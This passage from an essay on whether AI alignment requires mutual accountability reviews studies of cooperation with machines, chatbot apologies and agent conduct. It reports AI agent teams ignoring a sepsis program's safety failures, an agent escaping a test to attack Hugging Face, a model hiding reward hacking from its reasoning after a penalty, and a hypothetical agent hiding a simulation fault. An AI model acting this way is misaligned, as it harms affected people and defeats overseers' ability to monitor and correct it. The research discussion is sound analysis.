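People broke promises to agents more often than to humans, even when dealing with the fair agents, which participants rated as more trustworthy than human partners. On Gilbert's account an agreement binds both parties equally, but these participants acted as though it bound them less when the other party was a machine. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, find the same imbalance across the research they review. People may expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return.

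### Rewards and punishments

People may behave better towards a machine that can respond to what they do. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly 2,000 people in groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, players decided how many tokens to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally, so the group did best if everyone contributed, but each player did better by holding back.

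Every player was human, but the experimenters told some of them that their three partners were machines. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from what people believed about their partners. Players who believed their partners were machines contributed 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens per round (95% confidence interval). Researchers call this gap the machine penalty.

In other versions, players could pay to reward or punish one another after each round. Either option raised contributions, but the machine penalty remained, at 2.2 to 5.9 tokens with rewards and 1.0 to 4.2 with punishments. When players could use both, there was no clear penalty (interval from −1.5 to 2.3). Compared with having only one option, having both raised contributions to supposed machines by 1.8 tokens but did not raise contributions to partners people knew were human.

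Makovi and colleagues developed their explanation after seeing the results, so it is tentative. When only rewards were available, players who thought their partners were machines tended to contribute less after receiving two or three rewards, as if testing whether they could get the same rewards for less. They stopped doing this when punishment was also possible. Players used only about 2% to 4% of their chances to punish, so the threat of punishment probably mattered more than the punishments themselves.

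Penalties and rewards can therefore make people cooperate with what they believe is a machine, but their behaviour does not show that they thought the machine had a right to complain.

### When people blame machines

People blame machines, justifiably or not. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, review many experiments in which people read about crashes. People blame a self-driving car more than they blame a human driver for a similar crash. But if a partly automated car and its driver both fail to avoid a pedestrian, people usually blame the driver more. Bonnefon and colleagues say the reason for this reversal is unclear, and that most of the evidence comes from driving.

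People are less outraged, however, when a machine discriminates than when a human does, perhaps because they suspect the human of doing it deliberately. This fits Strawson's view that resentment responds to ill will. The crash experiments fit it less well, since few people would suspect either a car or a careless driver of wanting to hurt anyone. People demand that self-driving cars be much safer than human drivers, which may explain some of the blame the cars receive.

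### Who does the work in a conversation

Most people deal with AI systems by talking to them, and usually neither side has betrayed the other. Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, compared 15,881 conversations between people and ChatGPT with 10,784 conversations between two people. They scored how closely each message resembled the one before it in vocabulary, style, politeness and emotional tone. People often adapt to each other in these ways when a conversation is going well.

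The resemblance between two people fell at first and then levelled off, while the resemblance between people and ChatGPT kept falling. ChatGPT produced more of the warm and moral language, and users produced more of the questions, reasons and connecting words that give a conversation its structure. When two people talked, they contributed about equally to that structure. When a person used softening language, such as hedges, thanks and apologies, the next message tended to resemble theirs more closely, but when ChatGPT used it, the next message tended to resemble ChatGPT's less. Mitiaeva and Xiao conclude that the human does the cooperative work in conversations with ChatGPT.

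That conclusion goes beyond what they measured. The human pairs were chatting, with articles to draw on, while many people use ChatGPT to get something done and so ask more of the questions. ChatGPT often apologizes after a mistake, and a user who then bluntly repeats the request will not sound much like the apology. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 Mini, are now old. The study gives some evidence that users mostly steer the conversation, but counting words cannot show whether either side felt it owed the other anything.

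### Assistants that respond to bad behaviour

Lange and colleagues, who want AI assistants to hold users to account, propose three kinds of response:

- *Distancing.* The assistant becomes less conversational, or gives only basic help, if a user is abusive or seems unhealthily attached to it.
- *Disengaging.* It refuses a request, such as one for help with cheating in an exam, and may ignore more serious ones altogether.
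- *Discouraging.* It tries to talk the user out of something harmful, such as an acid attack.

An assistant should usually start with a mild response and go further only if the behaviour is serious or continues. Lange and colleagues give three reasons for responding at all. Users may harm themselves if nobody challenges them, harm other people, or carry rude habits into their human relationships. The last reason is a prediction, and Lange and colleagues call for experiments on when such responses would be appropriate.

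This accountability runs in one direction, from users to the assistant, and the proposal treats the developer's accountability as a separate subject.

One objection is that the assistant would be paternalistic, interfering with people for their own good. Lange and colleagues accept that discouraging is more paternalistic than the other two responses, and they take no position on how to balance a user's autonomy against protection. Their example of an acid attack illustrates the problem poorly, because stopping the attack protects the victim. The objection is stronger against their suggestion that an assistant could criticise a user's heavy drinking. A friend who did this would know the drinker and have to live with the drinker's reply. The assistant may have seen only a few of the user's messages, and one developer's view of how much drinking is too much could affect millions of people.

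Whether interference is appropriate also depends on the assistant's role. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical chatbot that changes the subject when a user says they are lonely and depressed. That might be reasonable for a maths tutor but would be a serious failure in an app that screens people for mental health problems. A general-purpose assistant has no settled role, which makes it hard to say what it should overlook.

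A second objection is that an AI system has no standing to blame anyone. People often reject criticism from a hypocrite or a busybody even when the criticism is correct. Darwall's requirement that demands be mutual raises a deeper problem, since the assistant never has to answer to the user.

A defender could reply that the assistant acts for someone who does have standing. A bartender who refuses to serve an abusive customer is enforcing the owner's rules, and a developer can set rules for its product too. This reply works well for disengaging, since a refusal doesn't have to express blame, but less well for distancing. A person who turns cold is usually hurt or disapproving, and if the assistant is neither, its coldness is only a technique for changing the user's behaviour. Strawson would recognise this as the objective attitude, in which the assistant is managing the user.

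In August 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 disengage by ending a conversation in its chat apps if a user persisted with abuse or harmful requests after several attempts to redirect them. It instructed the models not to do this when someone might be about to hurt themselves or others. The user loses little, because they can immediately start a new conversation or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

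Anthropic's reason for letting Claude end conversations was different from any that Lange and colleagues give. In tests, Claude had shown what looked like distress when users sought harmful material. Anthropic did not know whether Claude had any welfare to protect, but it considered the feature a precaution with little downside. Ending a conversation is therefore closer to protecting oneself from an abusive user than to holding that user to account.

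### Teams of AI agents

AI agents also work with one another, so one may be able to catch another's mistake. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this. A manager agent divided a programming job among eight coding agents, all running on the same Claude model. The researchers compared the result with a single agent's work.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but they couldn't do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating only the 27 patients out of 100 needed to meet the first goal would bring the average to $1,445. The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice, and teams sacrificed safety more often.

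With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With the two least capable models, the gaps were only about 1 and 5 points. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on one task, therefore did not reliably predict how a team would do on another task.

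Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was sending sick patients home, and to try to fix it. Some agents saw the problem but ignored it, explained it away or said that someone else should deal with it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, so they can't be sure that they caused the gap. In the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant.

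Having agents check one another's work did not reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other and reviews by the manager, and they also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat on the sepsis task. The analysis of diffusion of responsibility left out the review arrangements, so it does not show why they failed. They probably failed partly because a reviewer approved or returned a single piece of work, and nobody had the job of making the finished program safe. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system did not solve the problem either.

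Giving that job to one coder worked better. This safety lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file, whoever had written it. On the sepsis task, teams with a lead caught 26 percentage points more of the cases than ordinary teams. When the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, the improvement was 32 points. The document seems to have made the agents more cautious in general, while the lead made it more likely that someone would test the program and fix it.

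Naming a lead was less effective in the news task, where it improved the safety score by only 1.5 points on its own, compared with 8.5 when combined with the document. In a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 with an independent ethics lead produced more ethical proposals than a single agent. All the teams used Claude models, so other companies' models might behave differently.

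A safety lead is responsible in the sense of having a job to do. Nobody blamed the leads when they failed, and they had nothing to lose. Their success is some evidence that a clear assignment, with the authority to carry it out, can improve AI agents' conduct without blame or apology. Mutual review looks more like mutual accountability, and it did worse. But the reviewers had no stake in the outcome either, so the comparison did not test everything that accountability between people involves.

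### A developer's apology to its models

Anthropic has also treated its models as possible victims. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. Anthropic apologises there to its models if its mistakes have already harmed or wronged any of them. It names no particular mistake, and the apology is conditional because Anthropic does not claim to know whether a model can be wronged. The constitution also says that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic does not use this as an excuse and accepts full responsibility for its actions.

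When Sam apologises, Ruth can refuse to forgive him. Claude's position is different because Anthropic's apology is in the constitution, which Anthropic uses to train Claude, so the apology helps shape how Claude responds to it. If Claude said it forgave Anthropic, it would be hard to tell whether this meant anything more than that the training had worked. Anthropic asks its models for their views on the constitution, but it decides what to do about their answers.

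Present practice is one-sided in other ways. A user can insult or cheat an AI system without owing it an explanation. An assistant can turn a user away, and a user who thinks this was unfair can do little except complain to the developer. The developer decides which complaints to act on, when an assistant may end a conversation, and how much to tell users about either decision.

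## Whether alignment requires mutual accountability

The imbalance of power between people, developers and AI systems is an obstacle to alignment only if alignment is a relationship between partners. Premise 4 is the claim that it is. But people use "alignment" in at least three senses, with very different requirements for an AI system.

### Three senses of alignment

An AI system is *aligned with intentions* when it does what the people in charge of it want. For example, Ruth asks an agent to book her a cheap flight, and it books one and leaves her other tickets alone. *Aligned with Whom?* calls this direct alignment and contrasts it with social alignment, which also considers how a system affects everyone else. If Ruth tells the agent to reserve seats on five flights under false names so that she can choose later, an agent that obeys does what she intends but harms the airline and the other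 passengers.

A system is *aligned with norms* when it follows standards that a community accepts, or would accept after fair discussion. Keeling and a co-author argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that human intentions give too little guidance to systems that work in many settings and affect many parties. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a contractualist alternative, in which AI systems follow standards that people can agree on despite their different values. According to the paper, people should find it much easier to agree on such standards than on how to rank every possible outcome. Where people have not agreed, developers could use the standards people would agree on.

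Working out a hypothetical agreement takes time and computing power, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems use approximations that need less of both. For example, an agent might follow a simple rule against false bookings in familiar cases and, in unfamiliar ones, work out what passengers and airlines would agree to.

In *alignment as partnership*, the system owes people certain conduct and they owe it something in return. If Ruth's agent promised to watch fares until Friday and stopped on Wednesday, she could demand an explanation. If she suspected it of deceiving her, she might owe it a hearing before having it shut down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) describes the kind of system that could be such a partner. It would reason, act autonomously and have a lasting identity, all in a morally demanding sense, so it could be held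 responsible and could make and keep promises.

### Where mutual accountability is necessary

Alignment with intentions does not require mutual accountability. Ruth can give the agent a task, check the result and change its settings without the agent ever recognising her right to complain. Her complaints are still useful because they can reveal intentions that her instructions left out. When she says that the agent should have asked before cancelling her return ticket, it can treat the complaint as information about what she wants and learn from it.

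Following norms requires more understanding. An agent that collects rent for a landlord will treat tenants badly if it can't distinguish one whose bank has failed from one who ignores every reminder. It therefore needs to understand blame, apologies and what makes an excuse good or poor. But it might understand these practices without taking part in them, as an anthropologist can understand a village's feuds without joining any of them.

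Alignment with norms also depends on somebody being accountable to the community, because norms change when people challenge them and a developer may be wrong about what people would agree to. The tenants need a way to object, and someone who can change the agent has to answer them. That person could work for the landlord or the developer. The agent itself doesn't have to answer to anyone or make demands of its own.

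Partnership does require mutual accountability, because partners owe things to each other and so can make demands of each other. If "aligned" means being a partner, premise 4 is true by definition. The accountability argument then establishes only that AI systems outside mutual accountability can't be partners, which need not trouble anyone who wants them to be safe and useful. A defender of the argument has to explain why partnership is the sense of "aligned" that matters.

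According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, philosophers in the Kantian tradition hold that alignment and the morally important kind of autonomy are the same thing. An agent that keeps a promise because it sees that it owes this to the person it promised has a reason that still applies when nobody is checking and when the situation is new. An agent that keeps promises because training rewarded it may stop when circumstances no longer resemble its training.

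This is a fair description of a risk in training, but partnership does not reliably prevent it. Sam knew what he owed Ruth and still overslept. Better training might also make a system's good conduct carry over to new situations, even if the system recognises no claims.

Alignment already includes what people may reasonably demand, so it presupposes someone with the standing to make demands. A defender of mutual accountability might appeal to this, but a system can meet people's reasonable demands without having the standing to make any in return.

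### Correcting a system and holding it to account

*Follow the Norm* (2026) takes its definition of accountability from Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Under this definition, an accountable party must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement. Lange and colleagues put more weight on sanctions, and add that only a party responsible for breaking a norm can be held accountable for the breach.

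Most of what happens after an AI system fails is different. The table shows four ways people could respond to the agent that cancelled Ruth's return ticket.

| Response | Who acts | What changes | What the agent must understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The developer | The weights, and so the behaviour of later copies | Nothing about the complaint |
| Shutdown | Whoever runs the agent | The agent stops working | Nothing |
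| Liability | A court or regulator | The developer's finances, and perhaps its precautions | Nothing |
| Holding the agent to account | Ruth, or someone acting for her | The agent's judgement of what it did, and its later choices | That Ruth had a claim, that it failed her and that she may ask why |

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that the first three responses cannot replace the fourth. DeBardeleben's main example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. The run may have failed because the physics became unstable. The agent could make it finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping the check that would reveal the problem, but the scientists would then receive a completed run with its most important fault hidden. A human scientist tempted to do this knows it could end their career,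 whereas an AI agent has no career, so the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

In DeBardeleben's view, a system can be well aligned without being accountable. The reverse is also possible, since an embezzler is fully accountable and steals anyway. DeBardeleben concludes that institutions should build controls around an AI agent and should not let the process that proposes an action be the only one to approve and audit it.

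DeBardeleben sometimes draws too sharp a contrast between accountability, which is supposed to influence a decision in advance, and engineering, which corrects a system afterwards. Training also works in advance. An agent trained to leave safety checks alone brings that habit to its next task, whether or not it has anything to lose. The scientist still has an advantage, because expecting to have to explain oneself also discourages shortcuts that no one thought to forbid. An agent could perhaps learn to consider how it would justify a step to the people affected, but this would be a trained skill, with no personal stake behind it.

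Some corrections also don't fit any one row of the table. For example, Ruth might change the agent's conduct by explaining why it should have asked her, if it accepts her reasons and makes a note to ask in future. In Shoemaker's terms, this looks like answerability without accountability. Smith, who rejects that distinction, would ask whether the agent had really made a judgement it could defend.

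DeBardeleben also applies the contrast to an incident in July 2026, when an AI agent escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced hacking, had reduced its tendency to refuse and had relied on a barrier that failed. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because it was pursuing the objective OpenAI had given it. This puts responsibility on the people who set up the test, but the agent was still misaligned. Attacking another company went against OpenAI's intentions and any reasonable norm.

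Developers might try to close the gap by giving AI systems something to lose. DeBardeleben warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects. The game models showed that having something to lose can keep players honest, but those players could not tamper with the record of their actions. An AI agent sometimes can, and having more to lose gives it more reason to try.

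### What happened when Google penalised a model's reasoning

Penalizing an AI system can encourage it to conceal what it does, even if it has no known interest in surviving. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out how a model reached its result. They particularly want to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by rewriting a test so that faulty code passes.

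*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's safety work on its latest model in October 2026. The full safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Over the course of training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

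If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end. It mentioned 89 of the first 100 but only about 80 of the 126, so the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to about 46. Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen fewer mentions and concluded that the model was improving.

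Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the decline. The comparison is weaker evidence about why shortcuts became more common, since models often learn more of them as training goes on.

A hospital that disciplines nurses for the errors they report will receive fewer reports, but it may not have fewer errors. Google's result shows that something similar can happen in a language model, even if the model does not fear punishment or mean to deceive anyone. Training penalized certain words, and the model used them less often. This matters for making AI systems answerable, because asking a system for its reasons is useless if earlier penalties have taught it which reasons to leave out.

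The result does not show that sanctions on AI systems always backfire. The penalty applied to the model's descriptions of its shortcuts, and a penalty that reliably caught the shortcuts themselves might have reduced them. The run also did not test accountability in the fuller sense, because nobody put a complaint to the model, asked it for an explanation or gave it credit for admitting a fault. It was one small run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

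### Hume's argument from unequal power

Penalties of this kind are possible because developers have almost complete control over their models. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what people would owe to creatures entirely in their power. He imagined a species that lived among people and could reason, but was too weak in body and mind to resist or make anyone feel its resentment, however badly people treated it.

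Hume thought that the laws of humanity would oblige people to give these creatures "gentle usage". But justice would not restrain how people treated them, and the creatures could have no rights or property. He would not call the arrangement a society, because society requires some equality, and here one side would command and the other would obey. This rests on his view that people invented justice because it was useful to them, and that it is useful only among parties who have something to fear or gain from one another.

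A developer's relationship with its models is similar in some ways. The developer can retrain or delete a model, and the model has no recognised means of making the developer regret this. On Hume's view, people would owe such a system no justice, and if it cannot suffer, they would have no reason to treat it gently either. That would rule out partnership, but not alignment with intentions, which could consist of command and obedience, or alignment with norms that people had settled among themselves.

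Many people find Hume's conclusion repugnant, because it takes justice away from those who need it most. Newborn babies can't make anyone feel their resentment, but other people can be indignant for them, and courts can act on their behalf. Hume also saw how the powerful abuse this reasoning. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine themselves in the position he described, and to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. So an AI system's weakness alone would not show that people owe it nothing. It would also matter whether the system had interests that people could harm.

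If AI systems became much stronger than people, people would become the side whose resentment had no effect. An AI system that restrained itself only because people could retaliate would then have no reason to continue. Mutual accountability that depends on roughly equal power would therefore fail when people most needed protection.

Tomasello's theory, which traces obligation to interdependence, raises a similar worry for a different reason. Today's AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, but this dependence could give them a sense of obligation only if they cared about having those things. If robots one day did the maintenance, even that dependence would disappear.

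There are several replies to these worries:

- *A sense of obligation can outlast the need that produced it.* People keep promises to the dying, who can do nothing for them or to them. Language models learned from the writings of people who feel such obligations, and might keep to them whatever the balance of power. Nobody has been able to test this with a system that was actually beyond human control.
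- *Weaker parties can combine.* No citizen can match a state, but courts, elections and a free press can still restrain it. People might restrain a powerful AI system with the help of other AI systems, provided that those systems did not side with it.
- *Standing does not depend on strength.* On Darwall's account, Ruth's right to demand something of Sam has nothing to do with her ability to punish him. People would keep their standing to make demands of a far stronger AI system.

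The last reply is philosophically sound, but standing protects people only if the stronger party already cares about it. Developers would need to make sure in advance that the system took people's claims seriously even when it could safely ignore them. That is the alignment problem again, and mutual accountability can't solve it because such accountability works only if the system already takes those claims seriously.

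One could draw the opposite lesson, that people should treat AI systems as partners now, while people still have something to offer, in the hope that stronger systems will later honour the relationship. That hope may be reasonable, but it depends on those systems respecting people's claims in the same way.

### Relationships that suit particular roles

Many ordinary relationships are unequal and still involve claims on both sides, although Hume treats equality as a condition of society. Earp and colleagues distinguish four cooperative functions of relationships: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. The behavior that counts as cooperative depends on which of these functions a relationship has. A manager may give an employee orders that the employee may not give back, and strangers can expect strict payment where friends would find it insulting.

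On this approach, whether an AI system needs to take part in mutual accountability depends on its role. A translation tool's relationship with its user is mostly transactional, and the user needs accurate translations. A companion that presents itself as a friend invites people to expect that it will care about letting them down. Norms may also need to change when one party is artificial. For example, a human tutor can refuse to teach at midnight because they need sleep, but an AI tutor does not get tired.

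Earp and colleagues also point out that these relationships are layered, because the company that provides the system shapes everything that passes between the system and the user. This makes partnership hard to achieve now. If an AI companion promises to keep a user's confidences, the company can still change the software without giving either of them a say.

Something like this happened to users of Replika, a companion app. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) cite a study which found that the company harmed users' mental health by unilaterally changing its characters' personalities. They argue that existing rules overlook such harm because they treat every encounter with AI as the use of a tool. Pasandi and Pasandi do not claim that current AI systems are conscious, but they propose assessing the relationships these systems create and giving the systems degrees of moral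 consideration without requiring proof of consciousness.

Their framework covers only what people owe to AI systems, which is half of partnership. People can have duties to a being that has none itself, such as a baby, so higher moral standing would not make a system answerable for its conduct. The Replika case also supports a duty to users more strongly than a duty to the system, because only the users demonstrably suffered.

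### Personhood as a set of obligations

Communities could also decide to make AI systems accountable before knowing whether they have the right inner nature. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society assigns because doing so is useful. An AI system's bundle could differ from a human adult's. For example, a system could be subject to sanctions without having a vote, or make contracts without anyone deciding that it is conscious.

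Leibo and colleagues base their model of an AI agent's responsibilities on maritime law. A court can arrest a ship and, if its owners do not appear, sell it to pay for the damage it caused. Nobody thinks the ship is guilty, but it is in the harbour, while its owners may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. The agent would need a stable address, such as an entry in a register, so that people could find it and hold it to its obligations. However, copying makes it hard to say which agent the address belongs to.

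This could get victims paid without settling whether AI systems are conscious, a dispute that may never end, but it does less for alignment. Arresting a ship makes shipowners more careful, but an ownerless agent has no owner to influence, and losing its money will change its behaviour only if it takes the risk of such losses into account. An agent that does may also learn to hide the money. Leibo and colleagues would say that whether to call such an agent accountable depends on whether doing so is useful. By that standard, a community might have good reason to make some AI systems accountable, but that would not mean a system without assigned obligations was misaligned.

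### Domestication as a model

Another possibility is that alignment between such different kinds of agent needs its own principles. People have lived for thousands of years with animals that are not moral agents. A guide dog follows rules that it did not help make, without understanding their purpose. Its owner does not seek its agreement and is responsible if it bites someone. Medieval courts tried pigs for killing people, which now seems absurd.

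On this view, developers should stop trying to build machines with human moral capacities. A large part of human morality is the ability to question and reform moral rules. A machine that only applied the rules would lack this ability, and building a machine that had it is not a realistic goal. People should instead train AI systems to behave well, while keeping the authority to make the rules and accepting responsibility for what the systems do. The rules would vary with the kind of system, its setting and how much people depend on it. A robot caring for people with dementia would need tighter limits than a factory robot that staff can easily switch off.

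Domestication is good evidence that safe cooperation between unequal agents does not require mutual accountability. But the claim that machines can't question rules is harder to defend now than when GPT-3 was the leading language model. Current models can criticise a rule and propose a better one, though it is disputed whether they make judgements of their own. Domestication also depended on people controlling which animals bred over many generations, and it worked with animals that were mostly easier to control than their owners. It is therefore a poor guide to living with a stronger and more intelligent agent.

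### Whether reliable conduct is enough

The simplest alternative to premise 4 is that an AI system is aligned if it reliably behaves well. People take this view of autopilots and medical devices. If a pacemaker fails, they hold its manufacturer responsible, not the pacemaker. DeBardeleben partly accepts the comparison, but thinks an organisation must exercise its responsibility through controls that work before an agent acts, because otherwise it can respond only after the damage is done.

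Reliability is difficult to establish because a system may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and Google's result shows that a system's written reasoning can become a worse guide to its conduct. Mutual accountability would not remove this difficulty. Developers would need the same evidence about a system's conduct and inner workings, and probably more of it, to find out whether the system recognised people's claims or only behaved as if it did.

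Two imaginary systems help to separate how a system behaves from whether it takes part in blame and apology. The first is harmless and obliging, but blame and apology mean nothing to it. Under the strong reading of the accountability argument, this system is not aligned. Yet it does everything its overseers intend and its community may reasonably demand, and its neighbours would have no practical reason to want it changed.

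The second system participates fully in mutual accountability. It listens to complaints, feels real guilt, apologises sincerely and pays for the damage, but it lets people down again the next week. Most people know someone like this, and some are fond of them, but they would not put such a person or system in charge of a power station.

A defender of the strong reading can still object that the first system lacks something valuable, and that people who live and work beside it will never find it the kind of partner they are to one another. That may well be true, and it could be a serious loss in a companion or close colleague. This is a reason to be careful about offering AI systems as friends, but it does not make the first system unsafe or misaligned in the other two senses. The comparison does not refute the weak reading, because taking part in blame and apology might still help developers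 build a system as reliable as the first one.

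## What an apology is and whether an AI can make one

Chatbots already say sorry often, whether or not alignment requires them to take part in blame and apology. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a user who told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its answers had been wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry to hear that, that it understood the frustration and that it wanted to help make things right. It then asked what the topic had been, because it could not identify the answer it had said sorry for.

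### What a full apology contains

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology*, writers increasingly agree that a person who genuinely apologises admits that the act happened and was wrong, accepts responsibility for it, expresses regret or remorse, and says they intend not to do it again. For apologies to a group, the entry adds an offer of repair. Repair also matters between two people, as when Sam buys Ruth a new ticket.

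The philosopher Nick Smith sets a stricter standard, the categorical apology, which has twelve features. The apologiser is responsible for the wrong, gets the facts right and accepts blame. They acknowledge each harm, without confessing to a small wrong to avoid admitting a larger one, and they name the moral principle they broke, which they share with the victim. They apologise to the victim directly and treat the victim as a moral agent. Their regret is unconditional, they mean what they say, and they feel something like guilt or sorrow. They make amends, and for the rest of their lives they resist temptations to repeat the wrong.

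Nobody could confirm the last of the twelve features on the day of the apology. On the encyclopedia's reading, Nick Smith holds that a proper apology must have all twelve. Magnus and colleagues read his list as a benchmark for measuring apologies, most of which fall short. Their reading is more plausible, because the other implies that hardly anybody has ever properly apologised. Their reading also allows that an AI system might make a weak apology rather than none.

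### Excuses, sympathy and polite regret

In *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, Kureha (2023) sorts replies to blame by what the speaker admits. Someone who apologises admits doing the act, admits that it was wrong and accepts responsibility. Someone who makes an excuse rejects the responsibility, someone who justifies the act rejects the claim that it was wrong, and someone who makes a denial says they didn't do it. An explanation can accompany an apology, an excuse or a justification. For example, someone could mention a late night to admit their priorities or to avoid blame for them.

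A person who says "I'm sorry you had a bad day" expresses sympathy and admits nothing. Copilot's reply was mostly of this kind. "I'm sorry if I hurt your feelings" is worse, because it suggests that the problem is the victim's reaction. Magnus and colleagues add the rote apology, such as a bank's recorded message about the delay in answering calls. Callers would lose little if the bank played music instead. A chatbot's rote apologies are harder to recognise because, as *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) points out, they don't follow a fixed script and may include details of the user's complaint.

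Most philosophers hold that excusing someone is incompatible with forgiving them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If Ruth learns that the police had closed her road, she has nothing to forgive Sam for. But if she forgives him for oversleeping, she still believes that he wronged her, so it is puzzling that his apology should end her resentment.

The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi argues that a person who wrongs someone implies that it is acceptable to treat them that way. That claim stands until someone marks the act as wrong, and the victim's resentment is a protest against it. When Sam apologises, he withdraws the claim, so Ruth's protest loses its point. But he can't settle the matter alone. By forgiving him, Ruth confirms his change of heart and agrees to bear whatever he cannot repair, such as a lost day of her trip.

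To forgive Sam, Ruth has to believe that he does not now intend to let her down again. She can still think that he might, and book a taxi next time.

On Hieronymi's account, people do not resent accidents, because an accident does not express anyone's view of how the victim may be treated. If an AI system's mistake is more like an accident than an act, the system has made no claim about how the victim may be treated, so it has nothing to withdraw. Any such claim would come from the people who built or used the system without enough care for the victim, and they would have to withdraw it.

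### The argument that chatbots cannot apologise

Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots lack both the linguistic and the moral agency that an apology requires. Their case has five main premises:

1. A speaker who apologises needs beliefs and an intention to communicate, and chatbots have neither.
2. To apologise is to do something, as an umpire does in calling a play, so it takes social standing as well as beliefs.
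3. A speaker who apologises needs first-person beliefs, and chatbots only repeat the first-person language in their training text.
4. An apology repairs a relationship only if each party recognises the other as a moral agent who can choose to change.
5. Chatbots can't make plans or cultivate long relationships, so they are not moral agents of this kind.

They conclude that a chatbot's apology is at most a rote one, however elaborate the wording.

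Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that the first premise is disputed. They cite Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think language models probably have representations at least somewhat like beliefs. The argument doesn't depend on this premise, because a system with beliefs might still fail the other tests.

The second premise is sound, but people can give standing to a machine. Tennis tournaments let electronic systems call the lines, and the calls count because the organisers have agreed to accept them. An AI system may therefore lack standing to apologise only because people have not yet given it that standing.

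To support the third premise, Magnus and colleagues point out that someone who hears "I am angry" concludes that the speaker is angry, not that they are angry themselves. They accept that chatbots can sometimes handle this shift in whom "I" refers to, but they see no self-awareness behind it. Children learn the word "I" from other people's sentences too, so learning it that way doesn't show that chatbots lack self-awareness. An agent with a log can also tell its own actions from its user's. Whether that amounts to believing "I did this" depends on how much self-knowledge models have, which researchers have only begun to measure.

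The fourth premise resembles Darwall's view that accountability is mutual. The fifth is supported partly by the fact that many chatbots have no memory between conversations, though Magnus and colleagues note that better versions do. They also observe that chatbots apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. A person who did this would only be smoothing things over. Developers can test for this fault and try to train it away.

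The more serious objection is that, even if a chatbot does better after apologising, the improvement need not come from any decision the apology expressed. Ufeoshi and colleagues make a related point about language-model agents in games, which may give "repair trust" as their reason for apologising and then defect.

But suppose Ruth's booking agent admits it should have asked before cancelling her return ticket, writes itself a note to ask in future, and later follows the note. The apology and the better conduct then have the same source. Magnus and colleagues could reply that a stored instruction is not a change of heart, but they would need to explain what else a change of heart involves, probably by appealing to feeling or conscious intention.

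Magnus and colleagues think that chatbot apologies generally can't be defended as useful make-believe, because users who pretend that a chatbot is sorry learn only about an imaginary character. They accept for the sake of argument that a chatbot's factual statements can be useful make-believe, as some philosophers hold. Someone told to look just above Orion's belt can find the right patch of sky without believing in the hunter. They allow one exception for apologies. If a chatbot apologised more strongly for graver mistakes, and declined to apologise when it had made none, users would learn something about the world from its apologies.

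### Institutions and spokespeople

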